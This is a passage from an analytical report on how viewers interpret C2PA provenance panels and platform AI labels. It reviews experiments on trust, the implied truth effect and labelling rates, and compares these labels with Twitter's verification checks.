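The objection is that participants rated their trust in the outlet's information generally, after seeing records for three pictures. A stock photograph of a bank can have a flawless provenance record even if the article beneath it is wrong about interest rates. On this view, people are reading too much into the records, much as they did when a medical credential made a post about car security more believable. Golaszewski and colleagues worry that C2PA's promoters encourage this by overstating what the technology does. The news publisher certificates that Bevan and colleagues describe confirm only which organisation signed, and do not assess its editorial position.

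How much credit an outlet deserves for openness depends on whether unreliable outlets can display it too. Suppose that 40 per cent of reliable outlets and 10 per cent of unreliable ones showed full panels. Seeing a panel would then quadruple the odds that an outlet was reliable. If unreliable outlets caught up, as phishing sites did with the padlock, readers could no longer use the panel to judge an outlet's reliability. Project Reynir, an industry scheme in Norway, aimed to have C2PA in 80 per cent of the country's newsrooms by the end of 2026. Good software could make the panels so easy to add that they no longer distinguish careful newsrooms from careless ones.

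None of the experiments can settle the argument. Trattner and colleagues assigned the credentials at random, which is the right way to test whether they cause trust. But reliable outlets were therefore no more likely to have them than unreliable ones, so the experiment could not show whether the trust was deserved.

A different experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would show everyone the same article and panel, but tell half of them that the outlet had chosen to publish the record and the other half that their phone added one to every outlet's pictures automatically. If trust in the outlet's other reporting rose only in the first group, people would be rewarding its choice to be open. If it rose equally in both groups, people would be extending their trust in the picture to the publisher without good reason.

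The researchers should also vary what the record contains. Some participants would see a flood photograph whose record dates it to the day of the flood. Others would see one whose record dates it to three years earlier, under a caption that presents it as new. The second record is a good reason to trust the outlet less, so if trust rose anyway, participants would be responding to the sight of a panel rather than the information in it.

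The openness explanation is currently most convincing for the full panel, which gave people something to assess. It is less convincing for the logo, which raised trust slightly but gave no information about how the picture was made. It is least convincing for the many participants who thought a badge on a picture rated the article.

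## What do people infer from an AI label, and from its absence?

An AI label indicates how a picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. But in several large experiments, people believed labelled claims slightly less, even when the claims were true. Labelling some pictures can also make the unlabelled ones seem more genuine, but this effect is small and not every experiment has found it.

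### What people hope labels will do

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-part study by the CISPA research centre, Ruhr University Bochum and a Max Planck Institute. The study began with five online focus groups, in which 18 people from the US and the EU discussed AI labels. Many liked the idea. One thought labels were great, "So you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not." This is also a risk, because someone who stops asking that question is relying on all AI content being labelled.

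Half of the participants said they would think less of content with an AI label. When the researchers asked how platforms might identify AI pictures, many suggested automatic detectors, but only a few mentioned metadata, which several platforms already used. Some were surprised at how easy metadata is to remove. Someone who thinks a detector scans every upload has more reason to trust an unlabelled picture than someone who knows that a screenshot can remove the metadata.

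### True and false claims with real and AI pictures

In April 2025, the same team surveyed 1,354 people, about half in the US and half in the EU. Everyone judged the same 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim. Half of the pictures were human-made and half AI-generated, and half of each kind came with a true claim, so the label was no help in working out which claims were true.

One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. The researchers considered three ways people might respond. They might think harder about every post, think harder only about labelled posts, or simply take a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

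The results fit the last of these best. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not. The paper gives percentages only for false claims with AI pictures, which people correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of the time with a label and 82.1 per cent without. The other figures are approximations based on the odds ratios in the paper's statistical model.

| Picture | Claim | Change in belief when labels were in use |
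|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | down about 3 points |
| AI-generated | True | down about 5 points |
| Human-made | False | up about 3 points |
| Human-made | True | no clear change |

Only the first of these changes is an improvement. On a standard measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, where guessing scores 0, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is safer to conclude that the labels did not help than that they did harm overall.

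Even without labels, participants did little better than guessing. They may have used the label because they had little else to go on, much as people used the account check when two similar accounts contradicted each other. The task may also have exaggerated the effect. The researchers asked people to find false claims and then showed them labels on some posts, so participants naturally supposed the labels were relevant. Höltervennhoff and colleagues add that some participants may have thought AI had written the captions too, in which case they misread the label and didn't just infer too much from it.

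Even so, about 76 per cent of participants who saw the labels wanted them on real platforms, and 58 per cent felt that the labels had influenced their answers at least a little.

### When is it reasonable to doubt the claim?

One of the false posts claimed that a migrant mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham. If a picture seems to show this and you learn that AI generated it, you have less evidence for the claim and should believe it less. One of the true posts said that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the television series *Wednesday*. A picture is hardly evidence for a casting announcement, so the label should make little difference.

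In principle, an AI label should lower belief in a claim to what it would have been without a picture. If belief falls further, people are treating the label as evidence against the claim. Every post in the survey had a picture, so the results cannot show how much of the drop was justified.

In some feeds, readers could sensibly treat the label as evidence against the claim. Suppose 20 per cent of false posts and 5 per cent of true posts used AI pictures. A label would then quadruple the odds that a post was false. The researchers had trouble finding true claims with AI pictures on fact-checking websites, and had to create them by rewriting the captions of false posts. But fact-checkers mostly choose claims that look doubtful, so their websites don't represent ordinary feeds well. The label would also become weaker evidence of falsehood as more honest publishers used AI pictures.

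### Headlines, articles and arguments

Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made it seem less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. However, the effect was only a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". People doubted the headlines labelled "AI-generated" because they assumed AI had written the whole item without human supervision. A publisher could correct this misreading by explaining what its staff did.

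*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample than most studies, with 3,861 British adults recruited from a panel based on randomly chosen addresses. Participants saw an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and a one-sentence notice that ChatGPT had generated the report.

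The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for it or on their general concern about misinformation. The label had a smaller effect on a randomly chosen half of participants who had read a short explanation of generative AI before the article. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that people who have just read that news organisations increasingly use AI are less surprised to see it disclosed.

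*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which messages about public policies moved readers' views by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of the people who were told who or what had written the message believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how persuasive or accurate they found the message. The author may matter less for an argument than for a news report, because readers can judge an argument's reasoning for themselves.

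Two studies of political pictures found different effects of labels on belief. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in total, in which labels made AI pictures seem less authentic and also reduced belief in the posts, including true ones. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that labels changed people's views about who or what had made a picture but not about whether it was truthful, which is how a label about origin should work. The first result matches the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues and the headline experiments, so a small loss of belief is the more likely effect, though it doesn't always occur.

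The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels made correct science posts less credible and false ones *more* credible. Labels would do more harm than good if this held generally, but the experiment was fairly small, and larger ones found that labels reduced belief in false posts. For now, the result is best treated as an exception that needs to be replicated.

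People also have to remember a label for it to have a lasting effect. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI picture, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed on average, and participants were poor at recalling the picture's source.

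### The implied truth effect

In 2020, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand published experiments in which they put fact-check warnings on some false headlines. People believed those headlines less, but believed the headlines without warnings slightly more. They called this increase the implied truth effect. A reader who knows that somebody is checking headlines may assume that one without a warning has passed the check, when nobody has looked at it.

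*Implied Authenticity Effect* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) converts the results of Pennycook and colleagues to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the headlines that carried them by 0.032 and raised that of unmarked headlines by 0.011. The second experiment used larger warnings, and both effects grew. In one version, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some headlines "verified", and the implied truth effect disappeared, because readers could see that a headline with neither mark was unchecked.

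Telling people how the labels work may be less effective. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after the labelling policy is explained. The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. People seem to interpret a label partly by comparing it with what surrounds it.

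### Do AI labels have the same effect?

First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked whether labels on manipulated media would falsely imply that everything else was unmanipulated. When an AI label is missing, a viewer may infer that the picture is real, or may go further and infer that the claim beside it is true. The first inference can be sound if platforms label enough AI pictures. The second is much weaker, because people can put false captions on real photographs.

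Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the first inference in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, half with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and said how likely it was that the event shown had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures had a label.

| Pictures | Effect of labels on perceived authenticity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| AI pictures with the label "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
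| All pictures without a label | +0.019 |
| Real photographs without a label | +0.024 |
| AI pictures without a label | +0.011 (could be chance) |

The increase for unlabelled pictures was about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect. It was clearest for real photographs, where it made people more accurate. There is only weak evidence that unlabelled fakes gained credibility, but the experiment was too small to rule that out.

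Participants in this experiment could have drawn a much stronger conclusion from a missing label than they did. Half of the 12 pictures were real, but two thirds of the nine unlabelled ones were. If participants had known this and had no other clues, their confidence that an unlabelled picture was real should have risen by 17 percentage points. It rose by about two. A smaller rise was reasonable, because they did not know how complete the labelling was and the pictures gave them some clues, but the result hardly suggests that people naively trust every unlabelled picture.

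One of the two groups saw a "Misleading" label, which warned that the post contained AI media and might mislead. It reduced belief by almost exactly as much as the "AI-generated" label did. Perhaps people already assumed that an AI picture was misleading, or perhaps they noticed a warning and did not consider the words. But wording did matter in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), where "Manipulated" reduced belief more than "AI-generated" did.

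*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Sanderson and colleagues found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI pictures. Their explanation is that seeing labels on other pictures suggested to people that an unlabelled one was real, but also made them more suspicious by reminding them that AI pictures were around, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no clear effect on unlabelled AI pictures either, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

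There is less evidence for the second inference, that a claim without a label is true. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines. But in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, belief in false claims with human-made pictures rose by about three points when labels were in use. A perfect AI labelling system would have left nearly all of these claims unlabelled. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the platform to label every false claim, or that the labels may have drawn their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception.

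In the group that saw faulty labels, two of the six false posts with AI pictures had no label. According to the paper's model, this group rejected the six posts about as often as people who saw no labels at all. The labels on the other four should have helped participants reject them, so the group probably rejected the two unlabeled posts less often than people who saw no labels. This evidence is indirect, since people who notice mistakes may also pay less attention to the remaining labels.

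Suspicion did not fully protect people. Of those who saw only correct labelling, 67 per cent said they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures, although there were none. The question was rather leading, but many people evidently doubted that the labelling was complete.

The implied truth effect has therefore been only partly reproduced for AI labels. There is fairly good evidence that labelling some pictures makes unlabelled ones seem slightly more real, and in one good experiment it made false claims about real photographs more believable. It is still unclear whether labelling also makes unlabelled AI fakes, the pictures that worry people most, more believable.

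### How much is a missing label worth?

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated, and platforms label 40 per cent of those and no real pictures. Of the 880 unlabelled pictures, 180, or about 20 per cent, are AI-generated, so a missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is real.

If platforms label 90 per cent of the 300 AI pictures in a set of 1,000, only 30 of the 730 unlabelled pictures, or 4 per cent, are AI-made. Viewers then have good reason to stop checking, so they will be less suspicious of those 30 than they would have been without any labels.

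Those 30 pictures are also unlikely to be a random selection. Most people who post AI pictures of cats have no reason to remove the label, but a person who wants to fake a news event does. Suppose that 30 of the 300 AI pictures are meant to deceive, and that their makers always avoid a label. These fakes make up 3 per cent of all the pictures, but 3.4 per cent of the unlabelled ones when platforms label 40 per cent of AI content, and 4.1 per cent when platforms label 90 per cent. As platforms label more AI content, an unlabelled picture becomes less likely to be AI-generated but slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake.

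### How many AI pictures do platforms label?

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested how often four platforms labelled AI-generated content in September 2026. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them to ordinary accounts. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 per cent. The table applies each platform's labelling rate to the same hypothetical feed, in which 30 per cent of the content is AI-generated.

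| Platform | Test uploads labelled | AI content among unlabelled posts, if 30% of all posts are AI |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 7% |
| YouTube | 63% | 14% |
| TikTok | 59% | 15% |
| X | 41% | 20% |

The rates come from only 8 to 17 uploads per platform, so the ranking could easily change. They also depend heavily on the AI tool used. Every upload made with Google's Gemini received a label, but only one of the seven made with Kling AI did. Ordinary viewers can't tell which tool someone used.

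Nearly all the test files still contained the signals that AI tools add to identify their output. For a more realistic picture, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 public posts found with search terms such as "flood" and "war". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, which they defined as generated or manipulated content that could pass as real. The platforms had labelled only 14 of these (33 per cent). In this sample, knowing that a post had no label would have lowered the chance that it was a deepfake from about 11 per cent to 8 per cent.

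Even that is probably too favourable to the labels, because the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs. Five posts they had classed as unclear or showing no such signs turned out to have a platform's AI label. If experts who spend a long time on a post can miss that it is AI-generated, someone scrolling past has little chance of spotting an unlabelled fake of the same quality.

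Users also can't see some labels until they open the post's description. Only 60 per cent of the AI labels the team found on Instagram were directly visible, compared with 82 per cent on YouTube and all of those on TikTok and X. If the same share of Instagram labels was visible on the test uploads, users would have seen a label on only about half of the AI content there, and the 7 per cent figure in the table would rise to about 18 per cent.

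Labelling rates can also change quickly. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier test in 2026 by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram labelled 14 per cent of uploads. The two tests used different AI tools, so the real improvement may be smaller. But if the rates are roughly right, a missing label on Instagram went from nearly useless to fairly good evidence that a picture was not made with AI, in less than a year. As with Twitter's check, the meaning changed without any visible sign, because an unlabelled picture looked the same as before.

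Low coverage does not necessarily make labels harmful. In the German experiment, labelling a fake lowered its perceived authenticity by 0.091 points, while unlabelled pictures gained 0.019. If those figures applied everywhere, labels would reduce total belief in fakes as long as platforms labelled more than about 17 per cent of them. The labelling rates of 33 per cent for deepfakes and 61 per cent for test uploads are both above that. The calculation favours labels by treating all fakes as equally harmful, when the unlabelled ones are probably worse, but it also leaves out the benefit of making people more confident in real photographs.

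### Missing labels and missing checks

A missing check on a Twitter account used to mean very little, because almost every honest user lacked one. If one honest account in a thousand had a check and no impostor did, a missing check would multiply the odds that an account was fake by only 1.001. A missing check meant more when an account claimed to belong to somebody famous. While legacy checks lasted, most celebrities on Twitter had one, so an account that claimed to be Beyoncé's but had no check was suspicious.

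A missing AI label is harder to interpret than a missing Twitter check. Users could often tell from an account's name whether it ought to have a check, but they can't tell from a realistic picture whether it ought to have an AI label, which is why they need the label.

A missing Twitter check could only make an account seem more suspicious, whereas a missing AI label makes a picture seem less suspicious. A user who wrongly suspected an account might look for the organisation's website and discover the mistake, but a user who is wrongly reassured by a missing label has no reason to look further.

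## Which causes of the Twitter misreadings are present in provenance labels?

Two of the six likely causes of the Twitter misreadings are clearly present in provenance badges in late 2026. A single icon or label often covers several facts, and different platforms can use the same words under different rules. Three more causes are partly present, and the sixth, an unexplained colour code, is absent.

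| Cause on Twitter | In provenance badges | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning changed but the icon did not | Partly present | Meta has often changed its wording, but it also changes its labelling rules without any visible sign |
| One icon had two meanings | Present | YouTube uses one label for altered footage and wholly generated scenes |
| Colours had no legend | Absent | The main platforms use words |
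| The same mark had different rules on different platforms | Present | "Captured with a camera" apparently allows minor edits on Instagram but none on YouTube |
| The mark was for sale or gave status | Partly present | Platforms do not sell AI labels, but camera labels could become marks of prestige |
| An older meaning persisted | Partly present | Most badges are too new, but Facebook is moving existing account labels to a narrower meaning |

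### Changing words and changing rules

While Twitter kept its blue check and changed the rule behind it, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, changed the wording of its AI label and largely kept the rule. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began adding the label in May 2024 to posts where it detected standard signals from AI tools or users disclosed using AI. The label read "Made with AI", and photographers soon complained that it appeared on real photographs they had retouched in programs such as Photoshop. In July, Meta changed the words to "AI info". It wanted wording that would also fit pictures people had only modified with AI, according to The Verge's *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’* (2024).

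Meta's new label, "AI info", was harder to misread than "Made with AI", mainly because it meant so little. It could go on almost anything, including a beach photograph with a speck of dust removed, which "Made with AI" would describe falsely. Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* calls "AI info" vague because it indicated only that a post "may" have involved AI. In effect, users were left not knowing whether it had.

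In September 2024, Meta announced another change to the label, meant to better reflect how much AI someone had used (PetaPixel, *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*, 2024). Two years later, Instagram users were complaining about a label that read "AI Content". The repeated rewording is confusing, but it at least hints to people that something has changed.

Users can't tell from looking at a post that the labelling rules have changed. Instagram's 2024 rules required users to label realistic video and audio made with AI, but not images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Meta extended the requirement to realistic AI images and said it would limit the reach of unlabelled posts it detected. If Meta enforces this well, a missing label on a realistic picture will become better evidence that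 the picture is real, although unlabelled pictures will look the same as they did before the change.

Older meanings are a smaller problem for provenance labels than they were for Twitter's checks, because few people have had time to learn one. Facebook may soon create this problem, though. In 2026, Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label, which Social Media Today describes as a mark for accounts that regularly use AI tools. Accounts with Facebook's label of the same name will now be labelled "AI-generated Page", which Meta says will help people recognise Pages that feature an AI-generated person instead of a real one. Unless Facebook sorts the accounts first, a real illustrator who honestly declared an interest in AI tools could appear to be an AI-generated person. Instagram has also changed its own label to one for "AI-generated profiles" (Android Central, *Instagram's new label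 for AI-generated profiles is on the way now*).

### One label for several facts

Like the blue check in early 2023, the Content Credentials icon marks very different things, both photographs and synthetic pictures. Young and colleagues explain that Microsoft's researchers first designed the underlying approach to certify authentic media, such as news reports, and that disclosing AI-generated content came later. A reader who learns about the icon from a news site may therefore not know that it also appears on AI-generated content.

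YouTube's AI label has a similar problem, although it has been easier to see since May 2026, when YouTube began placing it directly below long videos and on top of short ones. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) calls it the "single label format" for all photorealistic content generated or meaningfully altered with AI. Viewers cannot tell from the label whether AI invented a whole street scene or changed one face in real footage.

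YouTube puts the disclosure only in the expanded description if the AI alteration was slight, or if the video is animated or plainly unrealistic. Viewers who don't open the description can't tell whether such a video has a disclosure.

YouTube also began detecting AI content automatically in May. Creators can change the disclosure if the software labels a video by mistake, but they cannot remove the label if the video came from one of YouTube's own AI tools or if C2PA metadata shows that AI generated all of it. This distinction is sensible because a signed record is usually better evidence than a detector's result. But viewers see the same label in either case, and they cannot tell when a dishonest creator has removed a correct one.

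### The same words on different platforms

YouTube and Instagram both use the label "Captured with a camera". On YouTube, it means that the video came from a device or app that supports C2PA and that nobody has edited its sound or pictures. On Instagram, the label also covers material with minor edits, according to AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026). AiSeek only summarises other sources, so this evidence is weaker than a statement from Meta would be. If AiSeek is right, someone who learned on YouTube that the label means "unedited" will misread it on Instagram.

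Google Photos shows a third version, "Media captured with a camera", in its panel for an ordinary picture from a Pixel 10. All three phrases can be based on the same kind of signed record, but each company decides which records qualify for its phrase.

AI labels vary in the same way. A journalist at Indicator made more than 200 AI images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content, but they did so inconsistently, and even LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best, left some posts unlabeled. What a person learns about missing labels on LinkedIn therefore may not hold on TikTok. The rules can also differ within a single app, since Meta tells users that it labels AI content differently in advertisements.

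People could misread Twitter's checks by applying a rule that still held on most other platforms. Provenance badges don't yet have a usual rule, so people may more often not know what a badge means and less often misread it confidently.

Colour is the only cause that platforms have avoided. YouTube, Instagram and Google Photos put the main message in words, so users don't have to work out what gold or gray means. But words can also need explaining. Few users could be expected to know that "AI info" described a post, "AI creator" described the tools an account used, and "AI-generated profile" describes the person featured in the profile.

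### Praise, blame and status

People wanted the blue check because it made an account look important, and later because anyone could buy it. An AI label, by contrast, is unattractive to creators. Instagram told users that its optional account label "builds trust", as quoted in Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels*, but had trouble convincing creators. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* argues that viewers tired of AI content scroll past anything with such a label, so honest creators lose an audience while deceivers leave the label off.

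That objection was strongest when labelling was voluntary. Under Meta's new rules, creators who hide realistic AI content risk losing reach, so they may now be better off disclosing it. The penalty could also lead to real pictures being labelled as AI. If Meta wrongly flags a photographer's real picture, the photographer can restore its reach by requesting a review or by declaring that it was made with AI. If reviews are slow, some photographers will probably accept the false label.

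Labels that vouch for a picture could acquire status more easily. The Fstoppers article complained that documentary photographers had no label for real pictures, and "Captured with a camera" is now such a label. To get it on YouTube, creators need a camera, program or app that supports C2PA. YouTube doesn't sell the label, but people with newer equipment can get it more easily than people with old phones. YouTube warns that a video without the label hasn't necessarily been altered. Young and colleagues share this concern and want the industry to work on displays and public education so that people don't dismiss authentic media that has no provenance record.

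The provenance record itself can also include signs of the creator's personal reputation. Photographers who use Adobe Lightroom can attach their verified social media profiles to exported pictures. According to Adobe's *Connect social accounts to Content Credentials*, this will build trust by linking the work to an "established online presence". A viewer who follows the link may then find a checkmark on the account and have to interpret that as well.

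### The UK government's trial

On 6 October 2026, the British government announced that it would test Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. In the announcement, *Content Credentials*, Government Communications says the technology helps the public check that content is "genuinely from government and has not been misleadingly altered". The government is using a provenance badge for largely the same purpose as Twitter's gray check.

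The promise about origin is reasonable, provided the certificate names a government body and the reader's software recognises it. The promise about misleading alterations goes too far, because no validator can judge whether an edit is misleading. A press officer could crop a photograph to make a thin crowd look large, record the crop accurately and sign the result.

The announcement also says Content Credentials show who created the content and where. They can include both details, but C2PA requires neither. Someone who checks a valid record and finds no location might wrongly suspect that somebody removed it.

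The government suggests checking a picture with free software such as Adobe's Inspect tool. Golaszewski and colleagues found that this tool still reported a Nikon signature as valid months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Most people will never run such a check, because they would have to save the file and open it on another website. Journalists and fact-checkers, whom the announcement also mentions, are much more likely to benefit.

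The greatest risk may be that people take missing credentials as evidence that content is fake. The trial covers only some government content, and platforms may strip the record from reposted copies. A citizen who has learned that real government pictures have Content Credentials could therefore reject a genuine flood warning because it has none. The announcement includes no warning about this.

### A speck of dust and an invented scene

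A picture can be partly synthetic, whereas an account either met Twitter's conditions for a check or did not. This creates an error that account checks never caused, because the same label appears on a lightly retouched photograph and on an image of a scene that never happened.

PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) describes a test of Instagram's "Made with AI" label. The writer removed a speck from a photograph of a beach with Photoshop's Generative Fill tool, and Instagram applied the label. Two older Photoshop tools could have produced the same result without triggering it. The label was correct about the tool, but viewers care about the picture, and the choice of tool made no difference to that. Edit records were never designed to be reduced to a phrase like "Made with AI", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate,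 Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024).

In September 2026, two years and several changes later, The Verge reported new complaints from users that Instagram was putting its "AI Content" label on ordinary pictures while missing real AI images. A summary of that report, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), gives the example of photographs edited with the background remover in Canva, a design program. The complaints are not a systematic test, so they show that the mistakes happen but not how often. The cause is also unclear. Instagram may have been misinterpreting metadata, or its detector may have been too sensitive.

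In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, faulty labelling seemed to cancel the benefit of labels without doing further harm. The evidence therefore doesn't support the summary's claim that the two kinds of mistake together are worse than having no labels.

A platform's decision about whether to label small edits can greatly change how often viewers interpret the label correctly, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a platform labels 100 pictures, of which 70 are retouched photographs and 30 are wholly generated. A viewer who takes the label to mean "AI invented this scene" will be right 30 per cent of the time. If the platform stops labelling 60 of the retouched photographs, 40 labelled pictures remain and the same viewer will be right 75 per cent of the time.

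Meta's December rules exempt minimal edits, so they should move Instagram in this direction. But the size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate its importance. Removing a minister from the edge of a group photograph may change as few pixels as removing a litter bin from the same spot.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes a better test, under which a picture counts as synthetic for a given question only if AI materially changed whatever that question is about. The photograph without the minister is still good evidence that the meeting took place, but not of who attended. No single label can be right for both questions, however carefully a platform sets its threshold.

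### Accurate records that give a false impression

Viewers can believe that AI invented the beach in the retouched photograph even if every statement in the photo's record is true and the label reports one of them correctly. Such errors arise when a platform reduces a history of several steps to two or three words.

Some people will exploit this. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. They group these with other deceptions that exploit how people understand and trust authentication tools. A stronger signature would not be enough to prevent them, because they rely partly on how viewers interpret the label. Young and colleagues suggest that verification websites show where a picture was edited, with small images of the original material when possible. A viewer could then see that somebody had edited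 a patch of sky but not the people.

Even without an attacker, an accurate AI label on a genuine photograph gives anyone who dislikes the photograph an excuse to dismiss it. A politician photographed with someone disreputable could point to the label and deny the meeting. Twitter's designers intended the check to count in an account's favour, so they did not need to worry that it would discredit an honest holder.

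A record can also mislead by leaving something out. Jia and colleagues note that a valid signed history may omit the event people are arguing about. For example, a record might correctly list the camera, date and crop when the dispute is over whether the photographer staged the scene. The more complete the panel looks, the easier it is for users to overlook the omission.

### The case that provenance badges will do better

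Provenance badges have no old meaning for people to unlearn, as the blue check did after 13 years. Most people start out knowing nothing about the badges, which is easier to correct than a confident false belief. The labels also use words, so someone who sees "AI-generated" for the first time already has a rough idea of what it means, unlike someone who first saw a gold check.

AI labels don't confer status, which should also limit misreadings. Impostors had an obvious reason to want a blue check, but few people want an AI label they don't deserve, so mistakes are more likely to come to light. Holders of a paid check had no reason to complain if people wrongly thought Twitter had confirmed their identity, but photographers did have reason to object to "Made with AI", and Meta changed the wording within about two months.

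Provenance badges can also give people the evidence in a particular case. In Google Photos, the "How this was made" section of the panel can show up to four categories of information, each with the name of the company that signed it, such as "Info by Google LLC", and the most recent signer first. Users who open the panel can see who is vouching for the picture and judge whether to believe them. On X, users had to take several steps just to find out what the check meant in general.

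Musk could change the meaning of the blue check because he owned the only company that issued it. Many companies share the C2PA standard, so no single owner can change the meaning of a signed record. A reader who distrusts one platform's summary can also check the file with another company's tool, if the file still has its record.

### The case that they will do worse

Most of these advantages depend on people looking at the record, and the experiments with padlocks and mock news sites suggest that few will. The common standard is of limited help because it covers the record but not the short label a platform displays. YouTube and Instagram can both follow C2PA and still disagree about what counts as "Captured with a camera".

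Provenance is also harder to understand than account verification. One sentence about subscriptions could explain the current blue check to a user. Jia and colleagues describe a newsroom that receives a video and needs to know which parts someone altered, where this version came from, whether the people in it consented, and what action the evidence justifies. A label can cover at most one of these questions, and viewers may assume it covers the one they had in mind.

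Viewers of provenance labels will learn less from practice than Twitter users did. People see the same accounts repeatedly on Twitter, so they can gradually learn which ones deserve trust. But each new picture has a different history, and viewers seldom find out whether they guessed right about it.

The number of files also makes mistakes unavoidable. According to Indicator, technology companies have already attached billions of machine-readable AI signals to content. X's reviewers spent about a minute on each application for a check. At that rate, one person working without a break would need about 1,900 years to review a billion files, so platforms have to rely on software. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026) expects in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that stricter enforcement could produce more false positives.

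Complaints will correct only some of these mistakes. Photographers will object when a platform labels their real pictures as AI-generated, but people who post unlabelled fakes won't complain. A platform that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to label less, which makes a missing label less informative.

AI labels that state plainly what AI did are more likely to avoid Twitter's misreadings than Content Credentials on news and government content. People are unlikely to mistake such AI labels for an endorsement, whereas publishers benefit if readers infer too much from Content Credentials. The "Captured with a camera" label seems the most likely to repeat Twitter's history, because it counts in a creator's favour, it is still scarce, and its rules already appear to differ between platforms. A company that wanted more creators to qualify could relax those rules without changing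 the label's wording.

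## Which designs reduce misreading, and how should a badge be tested?

Words beside an icon usually make it clearer, and the European Union added text to its new AI icons in 2026 after testing the icons on the public. Clear wording does less to stop people from treating a picture's origin as evidence about the claim beside it. Researchers testing a badge therefore have to ask separately about each conclusion people might draw from it.

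### Words for AI and words for deception

Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand tested how people interpret possible label terms. Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* reports that they surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Each person received one of nine terms at random, read descriptions of 20 types of content, and said whether the term applied to each.

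| Term | What people mainly applied it to |
|---|---|
| "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool", "AI manipulated" | Content made with AI |
| "Deepfake", "manipulated" | Misleading content, whether or not AI made it |
| "Edited", "synthetic", "not real" | Neither of these in particular |

The results varied little with age, education or digital literacy, but the ninth term, "artificial", did not translate well. It suggested automation to speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese, but human involvement to speakers of Chinese.

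This is good evidence about vocabulary. "Synthetic", for instance, is popular with specialists but a poor choice for a public label. However, participants did not see the terms on pictures, so the survey could not show what a label would lead them to believe.

Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on real posts in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The post had either no label, a process label describing how the image was made, or a harm label warning that it might deceive. After an unrelated task, participants said how much they believed the post's main claim.

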